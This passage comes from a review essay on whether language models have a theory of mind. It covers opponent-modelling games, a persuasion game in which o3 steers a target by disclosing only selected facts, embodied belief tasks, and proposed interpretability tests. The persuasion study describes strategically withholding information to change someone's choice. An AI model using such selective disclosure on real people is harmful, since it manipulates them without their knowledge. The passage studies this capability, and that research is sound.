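|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B distilled version | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

LLaMA-2 predicted its opponent almost perfectly but played almost at random. Telling a model the opponent's next move didn't fully fix this, as Llama-3 70B still had a regret of 0.24 with that information. These models are old. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 in the last row, a small model trained on the output of a larger reasoning model, adapted better than it predicted. It did much worse against an opponent who responded to its moves, with a regret of 0.91.

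So a player can be good at predicting an opponent or at adapting to it without being good at both, which casts some doubt on the idea that both abilities draw on one model of the opponent. Good play doesn't prove that a player has such a model either. The simple learning program beat nearly every language model, though it just keeps a table of which moves have worked and contains nothing like a belief or a desire.

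Riemer and colleagues accept this. They define theory of mind by what a system can do, so a system that adapts well to its partners doesn't have to represent their mental states. Muchovej and colleagues care about that representation because they think only a real causal theory would justify trusting a model's social judgement in situations far from its training data. The disagreement is partly about the test's purpose. A developer choosing a model for a fixed task can measure adaptation on that task, but if nobody knows what produced a model's scores on familiar tasks, those scores are a poor guide to its performance on unfamiliar ones.

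### Acting to change a belief

To change someone's mind on purpose, a persuader needs a causal model, or something that does the same job, to anticipate how a new fact will affect the other person's choice. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) builds a game around this, in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose proposal A out of three. The target starts out preferring C and lacks four of the nine relevant facts. Learning two of the missing facts would make it choose A, but learning all four would make it choose B. The persuader must find out what the target knows and values, then disclose only the facts that lead it to choose A.

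The target was a program that chose strictly by its values, answered questions truthfully and volunteered nothing. The persuaders were people and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025:

| Persuader | Target's knowledge and values shown | Target's knowledge and values hidden |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 65% | 6% |
| People | 22% | 29% |

Disclosing facts at random would succeed at most about 10% of the time. When o3 had to find out the target's state of mind, it asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 against 6.1 per game) and disclosed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5). Moore and colleagues suggest that people use a causal theory of mind, while o3 has an associative one that links cues about mental states to likely behaviour. Matching facts to preferences is enough to succeed when the target's state of mind is fully shown.

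The paper also lists other explanations, including weak multi-step planning and an unhelpful partner that gives few conversational cues. Weak planning explains the result at least as well as a missing theory does, because o3 could work out which facts would persuade a target whose values it knew, scoring 65%.

People also did poorly, at 29%. When human targets replaced the program, o3 persuaded them more often than human persuaders did, so success with real people doesn't require the kind of planning the game was built to detect.

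*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* requires a model to create beliefs by moving people and objects instead of talking. Each task also has a version in which the model reads a finished story and answers questions. On 440 tasks involving false beliefs, Claude Opus 4.1 answered all the questions correctly for 356 but achieved the goal in only 160. GPT-5 answered all the questions correctly for 338 and achieved the goal in 350.

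GPT-5 passed nearly as many tasks by acting as by answering, but not always the same ones. It passed 74 only by acting and 62 only by answering, and failed 28 both ways. If the two kinds of failure were independent, it would have failed about 21 both ways, so they were only slightly related. The characters in these tasks always go where the model sends them and believe what they see. Their desires play no part, so the tasks don't test that half of the causal theory.

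*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts several agents in a simulated house, where each has private information and can send only a few messages. On the harder half of the tasks, none of seven models, including GPT-5.4, completed any task in all three attempts, though on average they answered 45% of questions about one another's knowledge correctly. This gap is partly due to the method, because the researchers generated these tasks from examples that were mostly tasks models had failed to complete, and they compared three successes in a row with an average over single attempts. On the other half, Gemini Pro completed 39% of tasks per attempt but answered only 28% of the questions correctly, so models don't always do better on the questions than on the tasks.

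### What the lookback experiments leave open

Prakash and colleagues tested only questions about beliefs, not whether models can predict actions from desires or infer beliefs from actions. Models may also use lookbacks for these tasks, but there is no evidence yet either way. A model could retrieve beliefs reliably without using them to predict behaviour.

Noor's story would make a good test. For the forward-action question, researchers could take the activations that record whether she saw the milk being swapped in one version of the story and copy them into the other. If the model predicts actions from beliefs, its answer should switch between serving the drink and starting again. Changing what the customer ordered while keeping her belief fixed should also switch the answer. For the backward question, researchers could check whether the model represents her belief the same way after reading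 "she serves the drink" as after reading that she missed the swap. Different representations would suggest that the two answers don't come from one theory. Steele and colleagues found a similar separation in a small Qwen model, where they could change the colour it reported without changing its answer about who should get the object.
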